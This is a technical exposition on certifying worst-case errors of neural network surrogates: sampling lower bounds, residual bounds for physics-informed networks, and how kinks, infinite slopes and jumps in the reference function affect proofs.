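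For each number of samples, they report the best training setup, judging each setup by the reference network on which it did worst. The largest error was clearly above the mean error throughout, and with one input it seemed to level off as the number of samples grew. In the case they illustrate, with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027 and the root mean squared error was 0.00039. The largest errors came from spikes in the reference network that lay between samples, much like the bumps in the proof.

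For the same network size, weight limit and number of samples, the theorem guarantees that some reference network leads to an error of at least 0.21. This is almost 80 times the largest error in the experiment, so random networks seem to be much easier to learn than the worst ones in the class.

The network mentioned earlier, whose largest error was nearly 70 times its mean error, had a formula with one input as its reference function:

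f(x) = log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x)

The network had 22 layers. After training on 1,000 random samples, its mean error was 0.0028 and its worst-case error was 0.19. Berner and colleagues use this result to illustrate the problem, but the large worst-case error comes mainly from the training, not from a lack of samples. The second derivative of f is at most 2,525 in absolute value, so straight lines between 1,000 evenly spaced samples would be within about 0.0003 of f everywhere. With random samples, an interpolation error of 0.19 would require a gap of about 0.025 between neighboring samples, which is extremely unlikely with 1,000 of them.

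### Smoother networks

The lower bound of Berner and colleagues applies only to ReLU networks, whose sharp corners make it easy to build a function that is exactly zero outside a small cube. In *Sampling Complexity of Deep Approximation Spaces*, Abdeljawad and Grohs (2023) prove a lower bound for smoother units, which square the positive part of their input. The worst-case error with m samples can't fall faster than m^(−8/d), so the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the input dimension d.

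Networks of tanh units need a different argument because they can't be exactly zero on a region unless they are zero everywhere. *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) therefore assumes that a computer rounds very small values to zero. The construction starts with a broad bump that is positive near its center and negative farther away. It then applies tanh(az) repeatedly, with a above 1, which pushes positive values toward a fixed positive number and negative values toward the negative of that number. The last layer shifts the result so that the negative part is extremely close to zero.

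In Grohs and Trödler's example, the network has 15 inputs, 12 layers of 45 units and weights of at most 2, and the computer rounds anything below 10⁻⁶⁹ to zero. Even with 10⁷¹ samples, every method has a worst-case error of at least 0.49 for some network in the class. These networks' outputs can't exceed 92, so the result is harder to dismiss as a matter of scale than the ReLU example. Computers can store numbers much smaller than 10⁻⁶⁹, but Grohs and Trödler note that normal rounding at about 16 digits hides the bump's tails just as well if the bump is added to a constant of ordinary size.

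### When more is known about f

All these theorems concern the worst function in a class, so a smaller class may need far fewer samples. For example, if f is a polynomial of degree at most two in 31 inputs, it has 528 coefficients, and 528 well-chosen samples determine it exactly. Since f is then a known formula, the methods for formulas can bound the surrogate's error. Berner and colleagues mention similar results for polynomials with few nonzero terms and for some kernel spaces, whose functions are built from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs.

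Chen, Long and Wu (2023), in *The L^∞ Learnability of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, show that the number of samples needed depends heavily on the kernel space. Their main examples correspond to infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, in which the hidden weights are random and fixed and only the output weights vary. If the hidden units are smooth, such as sigmoids, the worst-case error after n samples is at most a constant times d^(1/4) n^(−1/8), where d is the input dimension. The number of samples needed is then polynomial in d, but halving the bound takes 256 times as many. If the hidden units are ReLU, every method needs exponentially many samples in d. *An L² Analysis of Reinforcement Learning in High Dimensions* (2021) proves similar exponential growth for functions that wide one-hidden-layer networks can represent with limited total weight.

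Chen and colleagues also cite a result by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma about typical functions rather than the worst case. For functions drawn from a certain random distribution, polynomially many samples are enough. This supports a guarantee that holds with high probability if the real f resembles a draw from that distribution.

Even for very smooth functions, the number of samples needed for a guarantee can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, d. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) describes a theorem by Erich Novak and Henryk Woźniakowski about functions whose values and derivatives of every order are at most 1 in size. To guarantee a worst-case error below 1, any method needs at least 2^⌊d/2⌋ samples. With fewer, no method can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than a surrogate that always outputs zero. This minimum is only 32,768 samples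 for the 31 inputs of the TGLF surrogate, but about 10¹⁵ for 100 inputs. *High-Dimensional Function Approximation* (2017) shows that the growth is still exponential if the method makes random choices.

Assuming that f has a particular structure can reduce the number of samples needed more than assuming that it is smooth. *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) avoids the exponential growth in this number for certain functions that are products of one-variable functions. *Several Approaches to Break the Curse of Dimensionality* (2013) limits how strongly f can depend on some of its inputs, which can also greatly reduce this number.

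A theorem that covers a smaller class of functions may also require an unusual kind of network. For smooth functions, *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (2024) proves good error bounds for networks that imitate polynomials and in which only the last layer is trained. The paper notes that the theorem does not directly cover standard training, which adjusts every layer. The proved bound on the width also grows like m^(3 + log₂ m) for m samples, which is about 10³⁹ units for 1,000 samples.

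The lower bounds apply when f can only be queried, so they don't limit a program that can use a formula for f. A verifier that bounds f over a whole box accounts for any bump inside it, however narrow. Mathiesen and colleagues knew the weights of the large ReLU network they compressed, so they could prove a bound without relying on samples.

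## What can be proved when the reference is the unknown solution of an equation?

The remaining case is a reference function known only as the solution of an equation. The shape u(x) of a stretched string under a certain load, for example, satisfies

−u″(x) = π² sin(πx) for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, with u(0) = u(1) = 0

This equation has a known solution, sin(πx). Most equations in engineering have no such formula.

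A physics-informed neural network (PINN) learns from the equation instead of from values of u. Its input is a position, or a position and a time, and its output v is the proposed solution there. Because v is an explicit function, a program can differentiate it exactly and substitute it into the equation. The difference between the two sides is the residual:

r(x) = −v″(x) − π² sin(πx)

Training lowers both the error in the values at the ends and the mean squared residual over a finite set of inputs, called the collocation points. The network needs smooth units such as tanh, because the second derivative of a ReLU network is zero everywhere except at its creases, where it doesn't exist.

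The main attraction of PINNs is speed. In an example from *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2024), a conventional solver takes about 60 seconds to solve an equation for the spread of contaminants in groundwater, while a trained PINN takes 2.7 milliseconds.

Since the residual doesn't involve the unknown solution, we can prove an error bound in two steps. First, we bound the residual over the whole domain and the errors in the initial and boundary values. Then we use a theorem about the equation to turn these bounds into a limit on how far the surrogate can be from the solution.

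### Bounding the residual everywhere

For a small network, interval arithmetic is enough. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, trained a PINN with 32 tanh units on the string equation, using 50 collocation points. They then cut the interval from 0 to 1 into 10,000 pieces and, for each piece, carried ranges for v, v′ and v″ through the network together. A layer of weights acts on all three in the same way. For a tanh unit with input z and output h, the chain rule gives

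h′ = s z′ and h″ = s z″ − 2 tanh(z) s (z′)², where s = 1 − tanh²(z)

The calculation proved that the residual is at most 0.077 everywhere. This bound is four times the root-mean-square residual at the collocation points, which was about 0.019. The residual is largest at the two ends of the string, just beyond the outermost collocation points at 0.01 and 0.99. Howard and colleagues used a single hidden layer because interval bounds become looser with depth.

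Eiras and colleagues developed ∂-CROWN for deeper networks. By the chain rule, the derivative of a network is a product of its weight matrices and the slopes of its units. Each slope depends on the unit's input, so ∂-CROWN encloses the slope between two straight lines, as CROWN does with the unit's output. For second derivatives, it does the same with the rate at which the slope changes. The equation may also contain products of these quantities, such as the product of u and its derivative in x in Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow. ∂-CROWN bounds such products with the McCormick relaxation.

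∂-CROWN reuses the bounds CROWN has already computed for each layer instead of substituting back through all earlier layers, so its running time grows linearly with depth rather than quadratically. It then splits the domain into boxes, always dividing the box with the largest gap between the proved bound and the sampled values. In 10,000 seconds on Burgers' equation, this bounded the squared residual by 13. Full back-substitution gave a bound of 178 because it processed fewer boxes in that time, and plain interval arithmetic gave 2,780.

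The table shows the results after two million splits on a laptop. All four equations have one position and one time as inputs. The original figures are squared residuals, so the table gives their square roots.

| Equation | Largest residual in a million samples | Proved bound | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers (fluid flow) | 0.13 | 0.32 | 3.2 days |
| Schrödinger (quantum systems) | 0.028 | 0.075 | 14 days |
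| Allen–Cahn (separation of alloys) | 3.28 | 3.29 | 7.8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption (groundwater) | 4.59 | 4.62 | 28 days |

Training the first three networks took 13 to 24 minutes each, so the proofs took hundreds of times as long. The bounds on the initial and boundary errors took much less time, at 40 minutes or less each.

For the last two equations, the proved bound is almost equal to the largest sampled residual, so the residual really is about that large. A smaller random test had missed the large residual of the diffusion–sorption network. A large residual doesn't necessarily make the network's solution inaccurate. The Allen–Cahn network had a mean error of only 0.0079 despite a residual above 3. Eiras and colleagues state that their method gives no formal guarantee about the solution error, but when they compared networks at different stages of training on Burgers' equation, those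 with smaller residuals tended to have smaller errors.

### How an error grows with time

The second step is easiest to follow for an initial value problem, in which u starts at a known value u₀ and changes at a known rate:

u′(t) = F(u(t)), u(0) = u₀

Suppose that F has Lipschitz constant L, that the network's residual |v′ − F(v)| is at most ε at all times, and that its starting value is wrong by e₀. Let e(t) be the distance between v and u. Two things can make it grow. The residual can push v away from u at a rate of up to ε. In addition, v and u are at different values, so F moves them at different rates, and these rates differ by at most L e(t). The distance therefore grows no faster than it would if

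e′ = L e + ε

Solving this equation gives the bound

e(t) ≤ e₀ exp(Lt) + (ε/L)(exp(Lt) − 1)

*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) proves it with Gronwall's inequality, a standard result.

The exponential soon dominates the bound. With L = 1, a perfect starting value and a residual of at most 0.001, the bound is 0.0017 at t = 1, 0.15 at t = 5 and 22 at t = 10. Reducing the bound at t = 10 to 0.15 would require a residual about 150 times smaller.

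If L is all we know about F, no better bound is possible. For u′ = u, a network with a constant residual of 0.001 has an error exactly equal to the bound. But u′ = −u has the same Lipschitz constant, and there the same residual never produces an error above 0.001, because nearby solutions converge. L limits how strongly F responds to a change in u but doesn't determine the direction of the response.

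Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of L = 5 over two units of time, where the factor exp(10) makes the bound useless. To avoid this, they divide the time into short intervals and compute a region that must contain the solution during each one. They use a separate constant for each pair of variables, each valid only in that region.

They tested this on the Van der Pol oscillator over one unit of time, using a network with two layers of 10 units each. dReal, the solver described earlier, bounded the residual. In the mildest case, the proved error bound was 0.017, while the error measured against an accurate numerical solution was 0.0003. In the case with the most abrupt changes, the figures were 0.23 and 0.0012. Across the five cases, the bound was between 54 and 363 times the measured error, even over this short time.

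### Equations that limit the error

The string equation has no time in it, and its errors can't build up in this way. The error e = v − u satisfies −e″ = r. Suppose that |r| is at most ρ everywhere and that v is wrong by at most b at each end. Now take the parabola

p(x) = ρ x(1 − x)/2

for which −p″ = ρ. The curve p − e never bends upward, since −(p − e)″ = ρ − r ≥ 0, so its lowest point is at one of the ends. There p is zero and e is at most b, so p − e is at least −b everywhere. It follows that e ≤ b + p. The same argument works for −e, and p is never above ρ/8, so

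worst-case error ≤ b + ρ/8

This is the one-dimensional case of a formula that Mukherjee and colleagues use for a whole class of equations. Howard and colleagues bounded only the residual, by 0.077. Applying the formula to that bound gives an error of at most 0.0096 plus the error at the ends, which was below 0.001. The proved bound is roughly 12 times the actual error, which was about 0.0009. That is still good enough for many purposes, and we use the known solution only to check the result.

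A small change to the equation can ruin the bound. Consider

u″ + 9.8u = 0, with u(0) = u(1) = 0

The only solution is zero. The function v(x) = sin(πx) has the correct values at both ends, and its residual never exceeds 0.07 because π² is about 9.87, but its maximum error is 1. For the string, a residual of about the same size guaranteed an error of at most about 0.01. If we replace 9.8 with exactly π², then sin(πx) and all its multiples are solutions too, so even a residual of zero doesn't determine u. The formula of Mukherjee and colleagues applies only when the coefficient of u is zero or negative, which excludes such cases.

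For the heat equation without sources, the bound grows only in proportion to the time T:

worst-case error ≤ the larger of the initial and boundary errors + T × largest residual

In one test the initial error was at most 0.00029 and the residual at most 0.00316. With T = 1, the error bound is their sum, 0.00345. If the equation also contains a term that makes u grow at a rate of up to c, the bound again grows exponentially with T. The initial error is then multiplied by exp(cT), and the residual by (exp(cT) − 1)/c instead of T.

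A certified residual may therefore be of little use. The Allen–Cahn equation that Eiras and colleagues studied has a growth rate of up to 5. They proved limits of 0.04 on the initial error and 3.29 on the residual. With T = 1, and ignoring a small mismatch at the boundary, these figures give an error bound of about 100, although the solution stays between −1 and 1.

Mukherjee and colleagues chose a milder version, with a growth rate of 1, and their network had a much smaller residual. The table compares their proved error bounds with the errors measured against a known or numerically computed solution. The figures for the last two equations use the L² norm, the square root of the integral of the squared error over space.

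| Equation | Proved error bound | Reference error |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson (a loaded membrane) | 0.0040 | 0.0018 |
| Heat | 0.0035 | 0.0027 |
| Wave | 0.00047 | 0.00025 |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.041 | 0.022 |

The bounds are only 1.3 to 2.2 times the reference errors, but for the first three equations the reference error is itself an upper limit. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated that limit by bound propagation on 10,000 boxes, the same way they bounded the residual, and the true error may be far smaller. For the heat equation in three space dimensions, networks of the same width had errors of about 10⁻⁸ at the test points. The Allen–Cahn comparison is better evidence that the bounds are tight, because its reference is an ordinary numerical solution.

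The first three networks were also easy to train. Each had a single hidden layer of 1,600 units with fixed random weights, so training only required fitting the output weights by least squares. Bounding each residual took 34 to 45 minutes on a large GPU.

Two of the derivations contain mistakes. The one for the wave equation omits a factor of √2. Correcting this could raise the bound to about 0.0007, which is still above the reference error. The derivation for a fifth test, on an elastic plate, assumes that a boundary error that is small everywhere is also small in a norm that penalizes rapid oscillation. This isn't true in general, so the published bound of 0.0155 is not proved.

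### When the residual is known only at the training points

Many users rely on the training loss and never bound the residual over the whole domain. Mukherjee and colleagues show with a simple example why this can fail. The equation is f(x) = 0 on [0, 1], so the solution is zero and the residual is f itself. For each n, let fₙ be zero at the points 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1. Between neighboring points, it rises to 1 within a distance of 2⁻ⁿ, stays there, and drops back to zero just before the next point. If these are the training points, the training loss is zero but the worst-case error is 1 for every n, so adding more points doesn't help.

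The same thing can happen with a differential equation. Take u′ = 0 with u(0) = 0, whose solution is zero, and let vₙ be the function that starts at zero and has slope fₙ. Its residual is zero at every training point, but vₙ increases between the points, and for n = 10 it reaches 0.99 at the end of the interval.

*Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version. For any finite set of training points and any other point x₀ inside the domain, there is a smooth function that equals 1 at x₀ but is zero at every training point, where all of its derivatives that the loss uses are also zero. Adding any multiple of this function to v changes the value at x₀ by that multiple and leaves the loss the same, so the training loss alone can't bound the error at x₀. The sampling theorems involve the same kind of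 hidden bump, but here the bump is in the network, so a verifier can find it.

To rule out such behavior, Mukherjee and colleagues require the networks to stay in a compact set, meaning that every sequence of them has a subsequence that converges to some function. In the worst-case norm, a common bound on the slopes and on the value at one point is enough to ensure this. The functions fₙ violate the condition because their slopes grow like 2ⁿ.

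The proof starts with a sequence of networks in a compact set whose residuals over the whole domain shrink to zero. Some subsequence converges, and if the residual depends continuously on the function, the limit has zero residual and is therefore a solution. If the equation has only one solution, every convergent subsequence has that limit, so the whole sequence converges to it. Compactness also lets us use the residuals at the training points, provided that the points eventually fill the domain. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the training loss whenever the network's Lipschitz constant exceeds a chosen limit.

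For a differential equation, a valid condition must limit both the slope of the network and how fast the derivatives in the residual can change. The climbing functions vₙ all start at zero and never have a slope above 1, so they satisfy a limit on slope, but their second derivatives grow without limit and they converge to the wrong function. The theorem about the penalty requires that a small change in the values of v makes only a small change in the residual, which is false when the residual contains derivatives. The appendix to the paper gives a way to compute limits on how fast the derivatives change for one type of network, but the paper's experimental check covers only the slopes. In a heat-equation test, the estimated Lipschitz constant fell from about 5,400 to 200 as the networks became wider.

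Even with the right condition, convergence is a statement about an endless sequence of networks and doesn't bound the error of any one of them. For a single network, Mukherjee and colleagues apply the covering argument to the residual:

worst-case error ≤ C × (largest sampled residual + allowance for the gaps)

Here C is the constant that converts residual into error, such as the 1/8 for the string, and the residual includes the boundary errors. If a verifier bounds the residual everywhere, neither the allowance nor the compactness condition is needed.

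### Predictions on a mesh

Anwer and colleagues avoid gaps between training points by having their networks predict the solution's values at the nodes of a mesh, with straight-line interpolation in between. The finite element method, a standard way to solve such equations, uses the same representation and turns the equation into a finite system AU = b, where U lists the values at the nodes. For a predicted list V, the residual is the vector r = AV − b, so there are no unsampled points where it could be large.

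For a linear equation, the residual exactly determines the difference between the network's prediction and the finite element solution. Solving a second linear system for each point of interest gives a vector g of weights, and the difference at that point is the weighted sum of the residuals, gᵀr.

Consider −u″ = 8 with u = 0 at both ends, which has the solution 4x(1 − x). With nodes at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, the finite element equations are

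4(2Uᵢ − Uᵢ₋₁ − Uᵢ₊₁) = 2

Suppose a network predicts 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8 at three nodes. The residuals are 0, −0.8 and 0.8, and their weights for the middle node are 1/8, 1/4 and 1/8. The weighted sum is −0.1, so the network's prediction at the middle node is 0.1 below the finite element value, which is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0.

The proof must still bound the distance from the finite element solution to the exact one. For equations of this type in one dimension, Anwer and colleagues give a bound that uses only known quantities. In the example it is 0.45, so the method proves that u(1/2) lies between 0.55 and 1.45. With 100 mesh cells instead of four, the bound shrinks to 0.018. The true value is 1 in both cases, so the bound is rather loose here. In two or three dimensions, their explicit bounds depend on how sharply the unknown solution curves, which another proof would have to limit.

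The exact correction replaces the network's prediction with the finite element solution, which one could have computed directly. Anwer and colleagues acknowledge this. They intend the method for networks that make many predictions, such as for a part under thousands of different loads, where a looser bound based on the size of the residual may be enough. They don't recommend it for solving a single linear problem to high accuracy. They also extend the method to nonlinear equations by bounding a Taylor remainder.

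### Why the check has to come after training

A theorem that some accurate network exists doesn't show that a trained one is accurate. Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in Numerics*, make the same point about theorems on PINNs, including those about the network with the lowest possible loss. They cite earlier proofs that, for some classes of training problems, a good network exists but no algorithm can reliably compute it. The difficulty already appears in linear programming when an algorithm can read its input to any precision but never exactly. In some cases, an algorithm can get within any distance of a best solution above a certain threshold, but no algorithm can reliably get closer than that threshold. Even a randomized algorithm can't do so with a probability above one half.

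A small example shows where such a threshold comes from. Let x and y be nonnegative numbers that add up to 1, chosen to minimize ax + by. If a is smaller than b, the solution is (1, 0). If b is smaller, it is (0, 1). Suppose that a and b are both exactly 1 and a program reads their digits one by one. It must answer after finitely many digits, so it would give the same answer if a later digit made either number slightly larger. The solution would be (0, 1) if a were larger and (1, 0) if b were larger, and any single answer differs from one of these by at least 1/2 in some coordinate. The answer (1/2, 1/2) is always within 1/2 of a solution in each coordinate, so the threshold is exactly 1/2.

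In this example, every choice has almost the same cost when a and b are nearly equal. An algorithm can compute the lowest cost, but not which choice attains it. The theorems cover whole classes of problems, so they don't show that training fails for any particular equation, but they give a reason to check each network after training.

Haugen and colleagues carry out this check in the L² norm. For the heat equation, they prove that the error at every time is at most a known constant times the L² norm of the residual, plus the L² norm of the initial error. To bound these norms, their program divides the domain into small cells, evaluates the residual at the center of each, and allows for how much the residual could change within the cell. The residual contains second derivatives of the network, so bounding its change requires bounds on third derivatives. Their algorithms compute these bounds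 for networks with two hidden layers whose activation function is a power of max(0, z), such as its cube.

If the error bound is above the user's tolerance, the program halves the cells and tries again. It accepts a network only after proving that the error is within the tolerance, so it is sound in exact arithmetic. It may run forever on an inaccurate network, because it has no step for rejecting one. Haugen and colleagues therefore describe a second program that works through a sequence of networks. If some of these networks converge to the solution, along with their first and second derivatives, this second program will find and certify an accurate one in finite time.

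The example is a network with two layers of 100 units for heat flow along a rod. The finest calculation used about 3.2 billion cells of width 0.000025 and took about 10 hours on one GPU. It proved that the L² norm of the residual is below 0.004, which contributes only about 0.005 to the error bound. However, the initial error has an L² norm of about 1.01, slightly larger than that of the initial temperature itself. Based on the published figures, the network satisfies the heat equation closely but starts from the wrong temperature, so it would fail the check.

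## What happens to the bound where the reference is not smooth?

Most of the bounds so far assume that f changes at a limited rate, and the sharper ones assume that its slope does too. Many reference functions break one of these assumptions somewhere. The force from a spring-loaded stop on a moving part is zero until contact and then grows with the compression, so its graph has a kink. The flow out of a tank depends on the square root of the water level, and a square root has infinite slope at zero. A heater's output jumps when a thermostat turns it on or off. A kink makes a proof slower, an infinite slope rules out a Lipschitz constant, and no continuous network can be accurate at a jump.

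### Kinks

Suppose the slope of f changes by s at a kink, and a program approximates f by a straight line on a box of width h. The simplest case is f(x) = s max(0, x) on the box from −h/2 to h/2. The line sx/2 + sh/8 is too low by sh/8 at both ends of the box and too high by sh/8 at the kink. Any other line has a larger error at one of these three points, so no line has a maximum error below sh/8.

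If a smooth function's second derivative is at most M in absolute value, the tangent at the center of a box of width h has an error of at most Mh²/8. With s = M = 1 and a tolerance of 0.001, the box can be 0.008 wide at the kink and about 0.09 wide for the smooth function. The smooth function's box could be wider still with the best line instead of the tangent. If the tolerance is ten times smaller, the box at the kink has to be ten times narrower, but the smooth function's box only about three times narrower.

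With one input this hardly matters, because only one box contains the kink. Halving that box four times brings it from 0.09 to below 0.008 and adds four boxes to the proof. With d inputs, however, the kink is a surface of dimension d − 1, and the program needs roughly (1/h)^(d−1) small boxes to cover it.

The table compares two functions on the unit cube, again with a tolerance of 0.001. The first is max(0, x₁ + … + x_d − d/2), whose slope along every axis changes by 1 across a tilted plane. The second is ½(x₁² + … + x_d²), whose second derivative along every axis is 1. The error on a box is up to dh/8 for the first function and dh²/8 for the second.

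| Inputs | Boxes along the kink (roughly) | Boxes for the smooth function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 250 | 256 |
| 3 | 141,000 | 8,000 |
| 6 | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 4.8 × 10⁸ |

With three or more inputs, the kink alone takes more boxes than the smooth function needs over the whole cube. A kink without the tilt, such as one at x₁ = 1/2, would need far fewer boxes, because the program would only have to cut along x₁.

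A ReLU network can reproduce the tilted kink exactly with a single unit, so the surrogate may fit it well. The number of boxes is large because the program approximates f by one linear function per box, and cutting the domain along the kink avoids this. Since f is linear on each side of the kink, two pieces replace 240 trillion boxes when there are six inputs. Each piece is the cube with one extra linear constraint, which solvers such as Marabou accept.

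A linear constraint can't describe a curved kink, but the program doesn't need to describe it if f is the larger of two smooth functions g₁ and g₂. The network is too low by more than ε if g₁ − N > ε or g₂ − N > ε somewhere, and the program can check these two conditions separately. It is too high by more than ε if N − g₁ > ε and N − g₂ > ε at the same input. Replacing g₁ and g₂ with the lower ends of their Taylor ranges turns this into two linear constraints on x and N(x), which Marabou can check together. The remainders then shrink with h², as they would without a kink.

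Both methods need a formula for f. When f is known only through samples, the kink could lie in any gap between them, and a straight line between two samples h apart can differ from f by as much as sh/4, so the samples would have to be 0.004 apart instead of 0.09.

A ReLU network used as the reference has a kink for every hidden unit that can switch. There are usually too many kinks to cut along one by one, so Mathiesen and colleagues replaced the Taylor expansion with CROWN's linear bounds in their compression test. If a unit's input ranges from l to u, CROWN's upper line is at most (u − l)/4 above the unit's true output, so the gap shrinks only in proportion to the width of the box, until the box is so small that the unit can't switch and the gap vanishes. The large network in that test had 5,120 hidden units, which helps explain why the proof took millions of boxes.

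### Infinite slopes

The slope of √x is 1/(2√x), which grows without limit as x approaches zero. No Lipschitz constant exists on an interval that includes zero, so the covering bound can't be used as it stands. But √x is continuous, and it satisfies

|√x − √y| ≤ √|x − y|

because (√x − √y)² is at most |√x − √y| (√x + √y), which equals |x − y|. If every input is within r of a sample, the term L_f r in the covering bound can therefore be replaced by √r. Keeping this term below ε requires r ≤ ε². For ε = 0.01, the samples must be 0.0002 apart, which means 5,000 samples between 0 and 1. A function with Lipschitz constant 1 would need 50.

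If we know where the steep point is, we can use far fewer samples by spacing them unevenly. Suppose we sample √x at the squares of 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, 1, which are 0, 0.0001, 0.0004 and so on. Then √x rises by exactly 0.01 from each sample to the next. Since √x never decreases, it stays between the two sampled values in each gap, so these 101 samples are enough.

The same idea works for building a surrogate. For functions on [0, 1] with Lipschitz constant C, a theorem in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a network of about C/ε step units, whose outputs jump from 0 to 1. The theorem doesn't apply to √x, but about 1/(2ε) step units are enough if each is placed where √x has risen by another 2ε.

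A ReLU network has a finite maximum slope, L_N, so it can't follow √x exactly near zero. Between 0 and x, the square root rises by √x and the network by at most L_N x. If the network is within ε of the square root at both points, the two rises differ by at most 2ε. At x = 1/(4L_N²), they differ by at least 1/(4L_N), so L_N must be at least 1/(8ε). For ε = 0.01, the network needs a slope of at least 12.5, which is not hard to achieve.

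Abate and colleagues included two models of this kind among their benchmarks, and note that such models occur in fluid dynamics, electrical circuits and hydrology. The first is

ẋ = y, ẏ = √x

with x between 0 and 1 and y between −1 and 1. The second is

ẋ = x² + y, ẏ = ∛(x²) − x

with both variables between −1 and 1. The cube root of x² has a sharp point at x = 0, where the slope is infinite on both sides.

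They used dReal, which needs no Lipschitz constant, to prove error bounds for both models. For the first model, training a network of 10 hidden units took 13 seconds and the proof took half a second. For the second, a network of 22 units took 31 seconds to train and 15 seconds to check. Flow\*, an established tool that computes a system's possible motion from Taylor expansions of f, couldn't handle either model because the derivatives are unbounded. It also failed on the water tank, whose starting levels in that test included zero.

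Mathiesen and colleagues certified both models over their whole domains, using networks with three layers of 64 units and tolerances of 0.03 and 0.02. An early version of their paper gives times of 10 and 40 seconds, while dReal reached its one-hour limit on both. On the original small networks, with looser tolerances, dReal was faster. (Their water tank is an easier test in this respect than the original, because its domain starts at 0.1.)

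Their theorem assumes that f is continuously differentiable, which neither model is at x = 0. For the square root, the calculation is still valid because it uses the slope only at the center of the box. On a box from 0 to 2c, the tangent at c lies above the curve, and the gap is largest at x = 0, where it equals √c/2. The program splits any box whose remainder range is wider than the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.03, it can keep the box at zero once c is at most 0.0036. If it starts from [0, 1] and repeatedly halves the box that is too wide, it ends up with [0, 1/256] and eight others. Covering [0, 1] with equal boxes of width 1/256 would take 256. The network may require further splits, but the infinite slope adds only a few boxes.

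The cube root of x² has no tangent at 0, so no box can be centered there. Once the program has cut the domain at x = 0, the remainder range on a box of width h next to the cut is (h/2)^(2/3)/3, which again shrinks to zero as h does.

### Jumps

Suppose that f(x) approaches a as x approaches a point p from the left, and b as x approaches p from the right. The size of the jump is J = |a − b|. If the network is within ε of f everywhere near p, then, because N is continuous, N(p) is within ε of both a and b. By the triangle inequality,

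J ≤ |a − N(p)| + |N(p) − b| ≤ 2ε

The worst-case error is therefore at least J/2. The proof assumes only that N is continuous, so it applies to ReLU and tanh networks of any size, however they were trained.

For a function that is 0 to the left of p and 1 to the right, a surrogate that always outputs 1/2 reaches this limit, so no network has a smaller worst-case error than this useless one. Petersen and Voigtlaender (2017), in *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks*, give the practical example of whether a material breaks under a given stress. The ACAS Xu table is also a step function if the score at each grid point applies to the whole cell around it. The network's worst-case error against that function is at least half the largest difference between neighboring scores.

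Shock waves in fluids also produce jumps. Eiras and colleagues studied Burgers' equation with the starting velocity −sin(πx). Without viscosity, the solution would form a shock at x = 0, and at time 0.5 the velocity would jump from 1 to −1 across it. No continuous network could approximate that solution with a worst-case error below 1, which is also the error of a network that always outputs zero.

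Eiras and colleagues used an equation with a small viscosity, which turns the shock into a continuous drop with a slope of about −150 at its steepest. This makes a proof possible, but the residual can still be large in small regions. The largest residual at 10,000 random points was 0.035, about a quarter of the largest in a test with a million points. The program also divided the domain very unevenly, concentrating its boxes near the peaks and troughs of the network's solution.

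### How wide the inaccurate band must be

A network with Lipschitz constant L_N can't cross a jump instantly. Let f be a to the left of p and b = a + J to the right, and choose a tolerance ε below J/2. If the network is within ε of f at some input x₁ on the left and some x₂ on the right, then N(x₁) ≤ a + ε and N(x₂) ≥ b − ε. The network therefore rises by at least J − 2ε between them, so

x₂ − x₁ ≥ (J − 2ε)/L_N

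This is true of every such pair, so the error exceeds ε throughout a band at least this wide. With J = 1, ε = 0.05 and L_N = 100, the band is at least 0.009 wide. If f also slopes on either side of the jump, with Lipschitz constant L_f there, the denominator becomes L_N + L_f.

A steeper network has a narrower band, but the worst-case error is still at least J/2. On a domain of length 1, about nine out of 1,000 random test inputs would fall in a band of width 0.009. With L_N = 100,000, the band could be as narrow as 0.000009, and 1,000 random inputs would all miss it 99% of the time. The larger L_N would also weaken any covering bound on the rest of the domain.

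### Leaving out the inputs near a jump

The most direct remedy is to remove a band around the jump and prove the bound only on the rest of X, where f is smooth. In the example, a band centered on the jump would have to extend at least 0.0045 to each side. Any system that uses the surrogate then has to recognize inputs inside the band and handle them another way, such as by evaluating f directly.

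*Exact Representation of Piecewise Polynomial Finite Element Functions by Two-Hidden-Layer Multilayer Perceptrons* (Hu, Jin and Xu, 2026) mentions earlier networks by Jin that match discontinuous piecewise linear functions exactly, except in bands that can be made as thin as desired.

We have to know where the jump is, but samples give only a range. In an experiment in *SUPN* (2025), one network fitted every training point perfectly but had a worst-case error of 4, because the training points did not determine exactly where the jump was and the network put it in a slightly different place. If we know only that a jump lies between two samples, the removed band has to include the whole gap between them.

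When f is a formula, the verifier can find the region to leave out. Any valid range for f on a box containing a jump of size J is at least J wide, so the verifier can never certify that box for a tolerance below J/2. It can still certify other boxes and list them. Mathiesen and colleagues stop splitting a box as soon as they find a real counterexample in it, so a large box may go uncertified even if the bound fails only in a thin band. Further splitting would recover most of that box, but the number of boxes needed again depends on the number of inputs. If the jump lies along a surface through the unit cube, leaving only about 1% of the cube uncertified takes boxes about 0.01 wide, which means roughly 10,000 boxes along the surface for three inputs and 10 billion for six.

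One of their own tests ended with a partial certificate of this kind. The network predicted 50 steps of the motion of a system with two variables, and the program certified 99.03% of the domain. The 29 counterexamples came from only two starting points, both near a corner of the domain, and the network's predictions from each were wrong at several steps. The reference function in this test was smooth, so the errors came from the network, and more training near the corners might have helped, though it would not help at a jump in the reference function.

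### Separate networks and step units

If the exact location of the jump is known, one can train a separate network on each side and use a simple test to choose between them. The combined surrogate can jump, so the J/2 limit no longer applies, and each network can be checked against a smooth function. *Discontinuous hybrid neural networks for the one-dimensional partial differential equations* (2025) uses this design to solve equations, with a separate one-hidden-layer network for each mesh element and a solution that may jump between elements.

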